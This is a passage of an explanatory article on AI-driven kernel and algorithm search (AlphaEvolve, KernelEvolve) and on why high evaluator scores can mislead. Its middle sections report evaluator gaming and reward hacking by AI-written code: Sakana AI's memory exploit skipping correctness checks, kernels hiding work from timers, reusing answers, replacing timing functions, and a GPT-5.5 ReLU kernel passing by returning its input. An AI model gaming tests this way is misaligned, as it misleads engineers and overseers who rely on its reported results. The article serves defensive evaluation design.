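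Novikov and colleagues say this keeps the kernel correct by construction. The argument is good, but the existing kernel has to handle every tile size the new heuristic might pick, including sizes nobody had used before. A different tile size can also change the order of additions, so the results may differ slightly through rounding.

The evaluator measured running time on real TPUs. Google automatically collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, used half of them in the search and kept the other half for testing. The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than the expert-designed heuristic did, which reduced Gemini's overall training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this is also a case of an AI system speeding up its own training. Google put the heuristic into production.

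A 23% faster kernel is consistent with a 1% reduction in total training time if the kernel accounts for roughly 4% to 5% of that time. The exact share depends on whether "23% faster" means 23% less time or 23% more work in the same time. The 1% figure is more useful for deciding whether the change is worth making.

Novikov and colleagues report the 23% speedup as an average "across all kernels" and don't say whether it comes from the held-out half alone or whether any shape became slower. The held-out shapes come from the same users as the others, so the test can't show whether the heuristic will work well for future models.

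The estimates of how much time the search saved engineers are also rather vague. The white paper compares days of automated experiments with "several months" of engineering effort, while in the launch announcement Novikov and colleagues compare them with weeks of effort.

### FlashAttention and a check for all inputs

In another experiment, AlphaEvolve did change the calculation's code. The code was for FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention, the central operation in most large language models. Google's compiler translates FlashAttention into a series of lower-level versions before the chip runs it. AlphaEvolve edited those versions for one configuration of an important model running on GPUs. The compiler produces them for debugging, and engineers don't normally edit them by hand. The compiler had also already optimized the code.

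During the search, the evaluator compared every modification with the original code on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed the stronger claim that the final version was correct "for all possible inputs". Novikov and colleagues don't explain how this was confirmed or how much rounding error the experts counted as correct. They might have checked that each edit preserved the calculation, or they might have used a formal tool.

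The kernel became 32% faster, or "up to" 32.5% according to the launch announcement. The code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs became 15% faster, so the gain for the whole module is between the two. These figures apply to the configuration that Google chose and may not hold for other models or chips. Google doesn't report using this version in production, but says engineers could incorporate the improvements into their code or compilers.

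### KernelEvolve at Meta

Meta needs many more kernels than an expert team can check one at a time. Its advertising systems use over 1,000 models on NVIDIA and AMD chips and Meta's own MTIA accelerators. *KernelEvolve* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the work of optimizing one kernel for one type of chip at two to eight weeks. A missing kernel can be worse than a slow one, because if an MTIA chip can't run one of the data preparation steps, Meta may have to move that step to separate servers. This adds 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay when the whole response has to take under 100 milliseconds.

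KernelEvolve is a program search that writes these kernels, mostly in the Triton language. It organizes candidates in a tree, where each new candidate is a revision of an earlier one. In a typical run on basic operations, the first 10 of 50 steps produce independent drafts. After that, the prompts include error messages, test results and timings from the candidate's ancestors. The system can concentrate on the best candidate so far, keep a varied population, or use Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising branches against neglected ones.

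The prompts also draw on more than 100 documents about the chips. These documents are especially important for MTIA, because its design is proprietary and language models' training data contains little about it.

The score is the PyTorch version's running time divided by the candidate's, so a score of 2 means the candidate is twice as fast. A candidate scores zero if it fails to compile, crashes or gives results outside the tolerance, so an incorrect candidate can score above zero only if the tests miss the error.

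#### What the 480 configurations establish

Liao and colleagues tested KernelEvolve on 160 basic PyTorch operations, such as addition and cosine, on three chips: NVIDIA's H100, AMD's MI350 and Meta's MTIA v3. The system produced a kernel that passed for all 480 combinations of operation and chip. It also passed all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public benchmark for AI-written kernels, though researchers have found faults in such benchmarks.

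The first result, which Liao and colleagues call "100% correctness", means that 480 kernels matched PyTorch, within a tolerance, on the inputs tried. This is useful evidence that the system can cover the basic operations on a new chip, but it doesn't prove that the kernels are correct on every input. Liao and colleagues also describe these operations as relatively simple.

The quality of the test depends heavily on its inputs. In the template that Liao and colleagues print, the program generates random square matrices at four sizes from 512 to 4,096, all powers of two. The values follow a bell curve centered on zero and almost never fall outside the range −6 to 6. Such tests would reveal little about how a kernel handles very large values or awkward sizes. The real tests may be broader, and for production kernels they include the shapes Meta uses.

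Each file that KernelEvolve generates contains the new kernel, the PyTorch version to compare it with, and the code that makes the test inputs. A separate program, which doesn't use a language model, writes the script that runs the comparison. But if the language model writes the PyTorch version and the inputs as well as the kernel, it could make the same mistake about the operation in both versions, and the test would pass. Liao and colleagues don't make clear how much of the PyTorch version and input code people fix in advance. A team copying this design would be safer if the search couldn't change either of them.

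One of Meta's kernels has a limit that the reported tests don't reach. The kernel looks up an ID in a sorted table by repeatedly halving the range where the ID could be. For speed, it fixes the number of halvings at 20, which is enough for a table of about a million entries. The reported tests use tables of 100 to 10,000 entries. On a table of ten million, the kernel might stop before finding the right place. The optimization is reasonable if Meta's tables always stay below the limit, but the limit has to be documented and preferably enforced.

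MTIA also offers fast versions of some functions, which look up approximate values in a table stored on the chip. Liao and colleagues note that these can reduce accuracy. The chosen tolerance therefore partly determines how much accuracy the search can give up for speed.

#### Where the speedups come from

KernelEvolve's largest headline result is a speedup of up to 17 times over PyTorch, for one normalization routine on Meta's own chip. The other headline results range from 1.25 to nearly 10 times.

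As in the Berkeley case studies, the gain depends heavily on the baseline. One example is a one-dimensional convolution, which slides a set of weights along a sequence of a user's past actions. PyTorch has a direct routine for this, but engineers can often make it run faster by treating the sequence as a two-dimensional image. Liao and colleagues measured both on the same production shape, using 16-bit numbers.

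| Chip | Speedup over the direct routine | Speedup over the engineers' workaround |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 1.77× | 1.35× |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2.30× | 1.62× |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75× | 1.25× |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54× | 1.06× |
| Meta MTIA v3 | 6.54× | 4.71× |

On the MI350, most of the gain disappears when the baseline is what a competent engineer would already do. The gains are largest on Meta's MTIA chips, and Liao and colleagues attribute this to the chips' less mature software libraries. On some MTIA hardware, PyTorch has to send unsupported steps to a CPU, so a kernel that keeps the work on the chip already has a big advantage. This benefits Meta, but it doesn't show that the search writes better kernels than an expert would.

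The gains are also specific to the shapes the search targeted. On a much larger, untargeted convolution, the H100 kernel took about twice as long as the workaround. In the researchers' tests of basic operations, a kernel for addition was correct but ran at only 0.70 times PyTorch's speed.

Another example is a kernel that shortens each user's history to a maximum number of events. Its headline speedup of 9.8 times comes from a case where every history is already short enough, so the kernel has nothing to cut. When it has to cut, the speedup on several features at once is between 1.4 and 2 times. An end-to-end production benchmark gives 2 times, which is probably the figure to remember. One row of the same results lists a speedup of 1.0, although the new kernel is less than half as fast as PyTorch, taking 0.313 milliseconds compared with 0.148.

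#### Production checks and human approval

Meta generates and validates kernels for each type of chip before deployment, then uses the fastest. For input shapes where the new kernel is slower, the system falls back to the existing PyTorch or vendor routine. This is a sensible way to keep a specialized kernel from slowing anything down, but it doesn't protect against wrong answers. Because the choice depends on the input's shape, a kernel that gives a wrong result on a supported shape would still run.

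Liao and colleagues report that KernelEvolve runs continuously in Meta's production infrastructure and generates kernels for hundreds of models. In the main text, they do not mention engineers reviewing or approving kernels before release. Such a step may well exist, since they list automatic generation, validation and deployment in one closed loop as a future goal, which suggests that people still do some of this work.

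Meta's blog posts don't make clear how the company approves kernels. In *KernelEvolve* (2026), Meta claims that the system reduces weeks of expert work, including debugging across different chips, to hours. According to the post, a larger system, the Ranking Engineer Agent, uses KernelEvolve. In *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026), Meta describes human oversight of that larger system at "key strategic decision points". But that post is about experiments on ad-ranking models, so it is weak evidence of a policy for approving kernels.

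### Encryption kernels tested on real chips

Google has described its checks in more detail for a different set of kernels, used in fully homomorphic encryption. This encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but the calculations take hundreds to many thousands of times more work. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to speed up three such calculations, starting from well-optimized code in two existing libraries, Jaxite and CROSS.

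The evaluator ran candidates on 100 physical TPU v5e chips. Its tests for one encryption scheme, TFHE, encrypted random inputs with secure settings, ran the candidate on them, decrypted the result and compared it with the expected answer. For the other scheme, CKKS, it used a hidden set of encrypted inputs and expected encrypted outputs. The evaluator scored only the candidates that passed, based on their measured running time. It also returned hardware measurements to the search, such as how much of the chip's memory and computing capacity the candidate used.

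Within 24 hours, the search produced these results:

| Calculation | Before | After | Reported speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFHE bootstrapping, which removes noise from encrypted data | 10 ms | 4 ms | 2.5× |
| CKKS rotation | about 4.9 ms | about 3.7 ms | 1.31× |
| CKKS multiplication | about 6.3 ms | about 5.4 ms | 1.18× |

Running the code on real hardware avoids timing errors from a simulator, but the team still had to decide what to time. It first tried to improve polynomial multiplication alone, but this didn't make the whole calculation faster. It made progress when the evaluator timed the complete bootstrapping operation. The times exclude compilation, which is fair for code that is compiled once and run many times.

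The results apply only to one kind of chip and its current software. Several of the improvements arrange data in a way that happens to make the compiler produce better code. A new compiler version could remove that advantage even if the kernel doesn't change, so the team would need to time the kernel again after major updates.

In an early attempt to improve a logic gate, the correctness tests didn't cover every value of a lookup table with three inputs. Gorantala and colleagues changed the evaluator to check all of them, and present this as a lesson in preventing candidates from exploiting weak tests. Three one-bit inputs have only eight combinations, so there was no good reason to test only some of them. The complete check covers every message but not every encrypted input, because encryption adds randomness and the same message has an enormous number of encrypted forms.

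The largest single gain came from removing a conversion to 8-bit integers, which cut one running time from about 6.3 to 3.5 milliseconds. The conversion was unnecessary because an earlier step guarantees values between 0 and 255, and the data was already in bfloat16, a format that represents every whole number from 0 to 256 exactly. But bfloat16 rounds 257 to 256, so the kernel could give wrong answers if someone reused it with larger values. Tests that always include the earlier step would never catch this error. A reviewer who understands the range of the data can spot that the kernel depends on this limit and document it.

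Encryption also has requirements that comparing outputs can't check. A faster version might use weaker settings, so the evaluator checks that any change of settings preserves a standard 128-bit level of security. Code can also leak secrets through its timing or memory use while giving correct answers. Gorantala and colleagues mention this danger for AI-written cryptography in general. They chose homomorphic encryption as a first case because the data stays encrypted while the kernel works on it.

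After the search, a human programmer reviews the best program and merges it into the original library. The team published the three main improvements to bootstrapping as separate changes to Jaxite, which are much easier to review than one large rewrite. Outsiders with access to the same chip can also time each change themselves.

Gorantala and colleagues want to reduce the human work by having a program check that the original and evolved code are functionally equivalent, but they call this an unsolved research problem. Equivalence checking works well for many circuits because a circuit has a fixed number of gates and engineers have spent decades building tools for it. Kernels are harder to check because they have loops, large arrays and a compiler between the source code and the chip. For now, the reviewer has to judge whether the new kernel will be correct on inputs the tests missed.

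## When a high score does not mean better code

A candidate can reach the top of the ranking without being better than the code it would replace. Suppose a search for a faster kernel produces a candidate that appears 5% faster than the current version. Four failures could explain the 5%, and each needs its own check.

| Failure | How the kernel got its 5% | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator leaves out a requirement | It uses twice the memory, which nobody scored | Try it inside the full system and measure everything that system needs |
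| The evaluator's own code has a fault | It finishes part of its work after the timer stops | Test it again with a separately written evaluator |
| The gain does not carry over to new cases | It is faster only for the matrix sizes in the tests | Run it on held-out cases |
| The measurement was lucky | Its one timing happened to come out low | Time it again |

One check can't replace another. Timing the kernel again wouldn't reveal its extra memory use, and a held-out test that relied on the same faulty timer wouldn't reveal the fault.

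In evaluator gaming, a candidate scores well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator rather than by doing the task better. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because the search keeps whatever scores well. A program that skips its work and still passes will beat programs that do the work.

### Requirements that nobody scored

KernelBench, the public benchmark on which Meta's KernelEvolve passed all 250 problems, tests whether a kernel is correct and how fast it runs, but not how much memory it needs. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added that measurement and tested seven language models. Of the correct kernels from the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 28% had higher peak memory use than the PyTorch versions. In production, such a kernel could make the system run out of memory and fail.

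A team can include a requirement in the score if it knows about it. The retailer Coolblue used AlphaEvolve to improve its 28-day demand forecasts, and according to a customer statement published by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, the evaluator strictly penalized forecasts that were too low. Without the penalty, the search might have selected a forecast that was more accurate on average but left Coolblue short of stock more often.

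It's harder to deal with a requirement that nobody has thought of. Held-out cases don't help, because the same evaluator scores them. A team is more likely to notice the problem if it runs the candidate inside the complete system. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels, puts each kernel into the software that serves a language model, then measures response times and the accuracy of the model's answers. But small gains are hard to see in a full-system test. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the running time and becomes 10% faster, the whole system gains only about 0.5%, which can easily be lost in measurement noise. A team therefore needs to test the kernel in isolation as well.

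### Sakana AI's correction

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a program search that wrote kernels for NVIDIA chips. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. In the original report, Robert Tjarko Lange described the accompanying archive of kernels as verified.

Outsiders then failed to confirm the speedups. In a statement quoted in the news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana AI acknowledged that the search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let it "avoid checking for correctness". Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, credits a Twitter user who had examined some of the kernels with spotting the problem.

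*KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the Scaling Intelligence Lab, the Stanford group behind KernelBench, describes an evaluator flaw that lets a kernel pass without computing anything. The evaluator reads the kernel's output from memory that still holds the correct answer from the PyTorch version, and it doesn't check that the kernel produced that answer itself.

Sakana AI's revised paper from September 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench problems. Excluding the problems with known loopholes lowered the average to 1.49 times. Some of the kernels that exploited loopholes had apparent speedups of 50 to 120 times, and a few results like that can raise an average a lot. The two averages cover different sets of problems, so the difference isn't a pure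 measure of gaming. But 1.49 is much more believable, and still a useful gain if it holds up in practice.

Some of the loopholes were in the problems themselves. For example, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, flagged KernelBench problems that apply a function called softmax to a list of numbers and then take the mean. Softmax turns *n* numbers into *n* positive shares that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/*n*. A program that returns 1/*n* without reading the numbers is extremely fast and mathematically correct, but it doesn't show whether the search can write a good kernel. METR's filters removed 43 problems for this and other reasons.

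### What later audits found

NVIDIA's benchmark *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) documents three kinds of gaming by AI systems that optimize kernels. Some kernels did part of their work where the timer didn't count it, and the evaluators didn't check that all the work was finished when the clock stopped. Others calculated an answer during the correctness check and reused it during the timed runs, because the evaluators didn't check that every timed run started from new data. Still others interfered with the test environment, for example by replacing the timing functions, or calculated at lower precision than the problem required. In these cases, the evaluators didn't check that the test code and the precision were unchanged.

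The size of the effect depends on the system and the problems. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), Hari, Balaji and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, found that their reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times as large if they hadn't filtered out gaming.

A loose error tolerance can let a useless kernel pass. For 16-bit numbers, KernelBench accepts an error of 0.01 plus 1% of the correct value. If every correct output is smaller than 0.01, a kernel can return only zeros and pass. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports two kernels that passed because of KernelBench's tolerance without doing the required work. An automatic cheating detector missed both because it looked for calls to existing libraries, and these kernels made none. The checks didn't compare the tolerance with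 the size of the correct answers. Both kernels came from ordinary sampling, without any search or training that rewarded high scores. A program search rewards high scores, so it would probably find such kernels more often.

An unfair baseline can also inflate a speedup, even without gaming. Under KernelBench's standard rules, Zhang and colleagues measured an average speedup of 1.43 times for GPT-5.5's kernels. With stricter tests and a fairer baseline, it fell to 0.88 times, so the kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. The fairer baseline turned on TF32, a setting that makes matrix multiplication much faster on recent NVIDIA chips but slightly less precise. For problems that combine several operations, this change reduced the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the stricter tests reduced it only a little further, to 0.85. Most of the apparent gain on these problems therefore came from comparing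 the kernels with PyTorch at a slow setting. The stricter tests mattered more for single operations, where they reduced the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the baseline was changed. The kernels came from single requests to the language models, so the results don't show how well a full search would do.

### Loopholes in mathematical searches

A high score can mislead even in mathematics, where the rules are exact. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon". In some cases, the evaluator checked an approximate condition instead of the exact one.

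One such condition is that a function must never be negative. A computer can't try every point, so an evaluator may check only a grid. For example, *x*² − *x* passes on a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 3, where it equals 0, 0, 2 and 6, but it is −0.25 at *x* = 0.5. If negative values raise the score, the search will tend to find functions that dip below zero between grid points. A finer grid makes the dips smaller but doesn't rule them out. The evaluator also needs a proof that covers the gaps, or at least a test at points the search couldn't predict.

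Georgiev and colleagues also mention loopholes that involved unreliable answers from cheap language models. Google Cloud also warns that such answers are easy to exploit, because a candidate only has to produce text that the model misjudges.

### How to count invalid runs

After finding invalid results, a team still has to decide what to do with them. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR estimated a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Both estimates used the same runs, so the counting rule alone changed the result by a factor of more than 20. METR doesn't consider either figure robust.

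A program search needs a rule for handling invalid candidates before it starts. The obvious rule is to give them all a failing score, but the team may not discover that candidates are exploiting the evaluator until the search has produced thousands of them. By then, deleting the first candidate that used the exploit isn't enough, because later candidates may descend from it. The team would have to correct the evaluator and rescore the whole database, or start again.

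### Gains that do not carry over

ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. KernelBench's tests for it used only numbers between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had written a kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the data had the same shape as the test data. The kernel passed, with a reported speedup of 374 times, but would have failed if the tests had included a negative number. This is both evaluator gaming and overfitting to the test cases.

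Zhang and colleagues' hidden tests repeat each problem with the inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. These tests changed the results on 11.6% of problems. Zhang and colleagues kept the input shapes the same because writing a kernel for one shape is a legitimate way to make it fast. A company whose input shapes vary would need to test those shapes separately.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, studied how well gains carry over in complete program searches. They recorded 121 runs of 100 iterations each, using four search systems, including OpenEvolve, and five language models. The tasks were six mathematical problems and ten from AtCoder, which runs programming contests. The dataset contains 10,672 programs with their scores, parents and prompts, so the researchers could rerun a search from an earlier point with something changed.

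The searches on the contest problems used public test cases, and the researchers later rescored 30 runs on AtCoder's private ones. All comparisons are between the starting program and the program with the best public score.

| Result on the private tests | Runs |
|---|---|
| Improved | 9 |
| No change | 12 |
| Worse by up to 200 rating points | 6 |
| Worse by more than 200 rating points | 3 |

"9 out of 30 got worse" slightly overstates the problem, because some of the six smaller losses are only one or three points. But the three large losses are serious, at 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points while another system, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610, although both had improved on the public tests. Pelleriti and colleagues write that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but by their own counts, three did.

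The study also suggests that much of the later progress on mathematical problems is just tuning. The researchers took 36 programs from the middle of searches, kept their structure and adjusted only their numbers with a standard optimization method. With only 24 evaluations each, this improved 22 of the programs. Tuning matched or beat the search's final best score in 13 of the 15 cases where they compared the two. In one case, the full search reached 0.521 and tuning an earlier program reached 0.886.

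It matters to a reviewer whether a gain comes from a better method or from better numbers. Numbers tuned to the test cases seem more likely to stop working when the workload changes, although Pelleriti and colleagues didn't test this. A team could also save a lot of evaluation time by stopping the search early and tuning the best program separately.

About 30% of the lines that the searches added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage. When the researchers repeated the prompts behind 36 breakthroughs ten times each, the language models almost never wrote the same program. The new programs typically ran and reached a median of 76% of the original score. The winning program is thus one of several that the search might have found, and a team that dislikes it for reasons other than its score can reasonably ask for another.

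Most often, edits changed numbers, but edits that added or removed an outside library were the most likely to raise the score, with 3.58 times the odds of other edits. A new library can create security and maintenance work that the evaluator doesn't score. The 3.58 figure is uncertain because a language model sorted the edits into nine types, and outside libraries were the only type where it agreed poorly with a human, though overall agreement was good.

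### How 6,000 equal programs can produce a winner

Klarna's search, described earlier, tried nearly 6,000 candidates. If an evaluator timed 6,000 equally fast programs once each, and timing noise had a standard deviation of 1%, the best program would look about 3.7% faster than the rest by chance. The 1% is an assumption, not Klarna's figure.

If the noise follows a bell curve and each timing is independent, the expected advantage of the apparent winner among *n* equal programs is

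*σ* × *E*(*n*), where *E*(*n*) = *n* ∫ *x* *φ*(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, *φ* is the standard bell curve, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that one draw from it falls below *x*. The integral gives the average size of the largest of *n* draws. With 1% noise, it leads to these results:

| Equally fast candidates | Apparent gain of the best one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% |
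| 100 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% |
| 6,000 | 3.7% |
| 100,000 | 4.4% |

The illusory speedup grows slowly with the number of candidates, but it's already large after 100. It's also quite predictable, since in nine out of ten such searches with 6,000 candidates, the winner would appear between 3.3% and 4.3% faster.

Timing the winning program again removes any apparent speedup that came from luck, because that luck doesn't affect the new measurement. If the old program takes 100 milliseconds and an equally fast program won with a score of 96.3, new timings of the winner will average 100.

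In a real search, some candidates are better than others, and the top scorer is usually both faster than average and helped by measurement noise. Suppose the candidates' true speeds and the noise both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1%. The best of 6,000 candidates would then appear about 5.3% faster than average, but its true advantage would be only about half of that. A fresh measurement would therefore show a smaller gain even if nobody had cheated.

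Noise can also misdirect the search while it runs. A lucky score stays in the database, so an ordinary program may become the parent of many new candidates. Google Cloud asks for a deterministic evaluator, but scores from timing real hardware can't be perfectly repeatable.

Klarna reports twice the throughput, which is far more than noise of this size could produce. The claim about quality is harder to judge, because Google DeepMind (2026) and Klarna's statement in the July announcement both report that the model's quality improved, but neither gives the size of the improvement. A small improvement, chosen from thousands of candidates, could be partly luck.

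Running the same test again might not settle that question. InfoQ reports that Klarna's search maintained bit-exact reproducibility, meaning a repeated calculation gives exactly the same bits. Training a model normally involves random choices, such as the order of the data, and a repeat that uses the same choices will reproduce the lucky result. A fair check of quality would use new random choices and preferably new data. Klarna may have done this, but neither account mentions it.

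### Does evaluation remove the language model's mistakes?

A common argument for program search is that automatic evaluation filters out the language model's incorrect suggestions, because bad code will fail the tests however much of it the model proposes.

The argument works if no incorrect candidate that the search produces scores as high as the best correct one. In the circle-packing example, the overlap check comes close to guaranteeing this. A proof of equivalence can do the same for a circuit if the evaluator requires one. For most kernels, the evaluator removes only the mistakes that show up on the test inputs, and no evaluator removes violations of a requirement that it doesn't score.

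Searching through more candidates makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one candidate in 1,000 contains an exploit that the evaluator misses. Among 6,000 independent candidates, the chance of at least one exploit is

1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%

One exploit may be enough, because a kernel that does no work is likely to be faster than any kernel that does. Even if only one candidate in 100,000 had an exploit, the chance of at least one appearing would still be about 6%. Candidates in a real search aren't independent, so one exploit probably leads to more, because its high score makes it a likely parent for later candidates.

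Automatic evaluation is very good at removing mistakes that lower the score, but it also selects and copies mistakes that raise it. An evaluator that is adequate for checking one programmer's work may therefore be inadequate for a search, even if the language model is no more careless than the programmer.

### How much each defence helps

Held-out tests are the best defence against gains that don't carry over, provided the search never uses them and the new cases differ from the old ones in ways that could reveal a failure. Testing the ReLU kernel on a thousand more positive numbers, for example, wouldn't have exposed its flaw.

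Isolation keeps a candidate from interfering with the evaluator. AlphaEvolve's markers stop the search from rewriting the scoring code, but a candidate that runs in the same process could still affect that code or its memory. *SOL-ExecBench* runs each kernel in a separate process, prepares the correct answers elsewhere, supplies fresh copies of the inputs for every timed run and checks that the timing functions are unchanged. These measures address much of the gaming described above, but they don't fix a loose tolerance or a badly chosen problem. They can also exclude legitimate methods. For example, to prevent hidden work, *SOL-ExecBench* bans a way of running tasks in parallel that some of its own baselines may use.

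Independent reimplementation means writing a second evaluator from the specification, without copying the first. If a candidate exploits a coding error in the first evaluator, the second is unlikely to contain the same error. The second evaluator can be slow and simple, because it only has to check the finalists. It won't help if both authors misunderstood the requirement in the same way, and it may be too expensive to build for something as large as a data-centre simulator.

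Georgiev and colleagues used a version of this for some of their mathematical results. They asked another AI system, Deep Think, to derive a formula for the size of the sets AlphaEvolve constructed, then compared the formula with the sizes they had recorded for several prime numbers. In one case, they also obtained a formal proof that a computer could check.

A chip's maximum arithmetic speed provides an easy, independent check on measured running times. The Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on NVIDIA's H100 chip. This takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion per second, so the calculation needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel's reported time is shorter, it hasn't done the full multiplication. The check produces no false alarms if the limit is right, but it misses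 a kernel that skips half its work and still takes 0.2 milliseconds.

Repeated measurement is the easiest defence to apply. *SOL-ExecBench* times each kernel 50 times in each of three trials, after warm-up runs and with the chip's clock speed fixed. If all 150 timings were independent, averaging them would reduce noise of 1% to about 0.08%. Timings from the same trial share some conditions, so the improvement is smaller. Doing this for all 6,000 candidates would be wasteful, but a team can time the best 20 again and pick one. Choosing among 20 also favours candidates with lucky timings, so the team can then measure the chosen one again alongside the old program.

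Averaging repeated timings doesn't remove an error that is the same every time. Dozens of the original KernelBench problems ran for only microseconds, so starting a kernel could take longer than its calculations. Averaging a thousand such timings would give a very precise measurement of mostly startup time. The Scaling Intelligence Lab solved this by making the problems larger. For example, the runtime of its ReLU test rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

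For a kernel search, the most useful check for the effort is probably to retest the finalists with a separate evaluator, using new inputs and repeated timings, because this covers three of the four failures. Someone who knows the system still has to look for missing requirements. The Scaling Intelligence Lab warns that after it patches known exploits, new ones appear that are often harder to detect. It strongly recommends that people carefully inspect high-scoring candidates even when every automatic check is in place.

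## What engineers approve, and how a release is staged

The Scaling Intelligence Lab advises inspecting high-scoring candidates by hand, but this leaves open what the inspectors should decide. "Human review" covers at least five decisions, and a team can make some carefully while unknowingly skipping others.

| Decision | What someone has to settle |
|---|---|
| Choosing the objective | What counts as better, and which rules no candidate may break |
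| Checking the evaluator | Whether the score really measures that objective |
| Understanding the code | Why the candidate scores well and what it assumes |
| Authorising the release | Whether the evidence is good enough for this system at this time |
| Answering for the result | Who responds if it fails and explains the failure afterwards |

The logistics company FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to plan routes for the trucks that collect boxes in a Polish warehouse. *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026) describes an evaluator that scored routes by the average distance per collected item. It penalized routes that overloaded a truck, left out an order, assigned the same box twice, passed over older orders or took too long to calculate. People chose all these penalties and the test data, which consisted of 60 tours covering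 more than an hour of work. They also had to judge whether the data represented the warehouse well enough.

The published list has no penalty for congestion, although several dozen trucks can share the floor and the winning algorithm builds routes around clusters of nearby items. Congestion may not be a problem in this warehouse, or other software may handle it. The score would not reveal a congestion problem, but an experienced warehouse worker might think to ask about one.

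A team can choose the objective and check the evaluator before the search starts, when there is no impressive result to sway it. The team can understand the code, authorise its release and take responsibility for it only after the search has produced a winner, which the team probably wants to use.

### JetBrains and the release decision

Dmitrii Batkovich says that JetBrains engineers keep control of the benchmark, the review and the release decision. That covers most of the items in the table, since the benchmark includes both the objective and the evaluator. The four steps in Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius' announcement end with direct deployment, and they cover fewer items because none of them involves a person reading the code. The announcement describes a product, not an engineering procedure, and customers can add their own checks, but a team that followed the steps literally would release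 whatever code scored highest.

JetBrains' *How We Use AlphaEvolve to Make Complex IDE Algorithms Faster* (2026) illustrates what such a team would miss. The company ran the search on the B-tree beneath the index that its code editors build when someone opens a project. A B-tree keeps entries sorted so that software can find them quickly. The evaluator timed candidates on artificial data and rejected those that failed unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual functions. Most sessions with more than 50 iterations improved the score by 15–20%.

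The engineers then ran five candidates inside the complete editor, on a sample project. Only two were faster by a statistically significant margin. The old code took 17.4 ± 0.5 seconds to index the project and the best candidate took 16.6 ± 0.2, a reduction of about 4.6%. Another candidate that had also done well on the artificial data took 17.5 ± 0.4 seconds, about the same as the old code. JetBrains planned to check next whether users benefit, and its post doesn't report a release.

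JetBrains claims a 15–20% gain only for the artificial benchmark, but the July announcement says AlphaEvolve improved the editor's performance "by over 15-20%", and InfoQ reports the same figure as faster code completion. Anyone who authorised a release based on the headline figure would expect three or four times the gain that the full test found.

### The argument for sign-off

Requiring human sign-off makes sense if the automated evaluators omit some requirements and reviewers have the time and understanding to notice what is missing.

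It's hard to dispute that evaluators leave things out. The in-house experts Bäuerle and colleagues observed needed many months to discover their hidden constraints. But that is also reason to doubt that a reviewer will notice an omission, because someone who spends an afternoon with one finished program gets far fewer clues than those experts got from watching many candidates.

Some requirements aren't visible in the candidate code. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (Kutenin, 2022) describes an example at Google, where engineers wanted a faster version of `std::sort`, the standard C++ sorting function. If a program sorts people by surname, `std::sort` doesn't guarantee which of two Smiths comes first. But the old version always gave the same order for the same input, and other code had come to depend on that. The engineers exposed the problem by shuffling the data before each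 sort. They ran all of Google's tests dozens of times and found a couple of thousand that relied on an order that wasn't guaranteed. Fixing them took about a year.

Even a long review of the new sorting code could have missed the problem, because it was in the programs that used the code.

The project also uncovered several hundred bugs in existing code, much of which had presumably passed code review. One kind of bug could be harmless with 30 items but crash the program with 31, because the library switches to a different sorting method above 30. A test with a short list would pass, and a reviewer would have to know about the switch to suspect a problem.

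Even a reviewer who could find a fault may not look for it, because a winning candidate has already passed all its tests and scored higher than anything before it. Psychologists have observed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, in professionals such as pilots and doctors. It's hard to know how much this matters for evolved code, because Google and Meta don't appear to have published how often their engineers reject a candidate that passed its tests. A team could reduce the risk by asking reviewers to write down which inputs and side effects worry them before they see the score.

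Sign-off also needs a real possibility of refusal. If everyone expects the reviewer to say yes, the step adds delay and very little protection.

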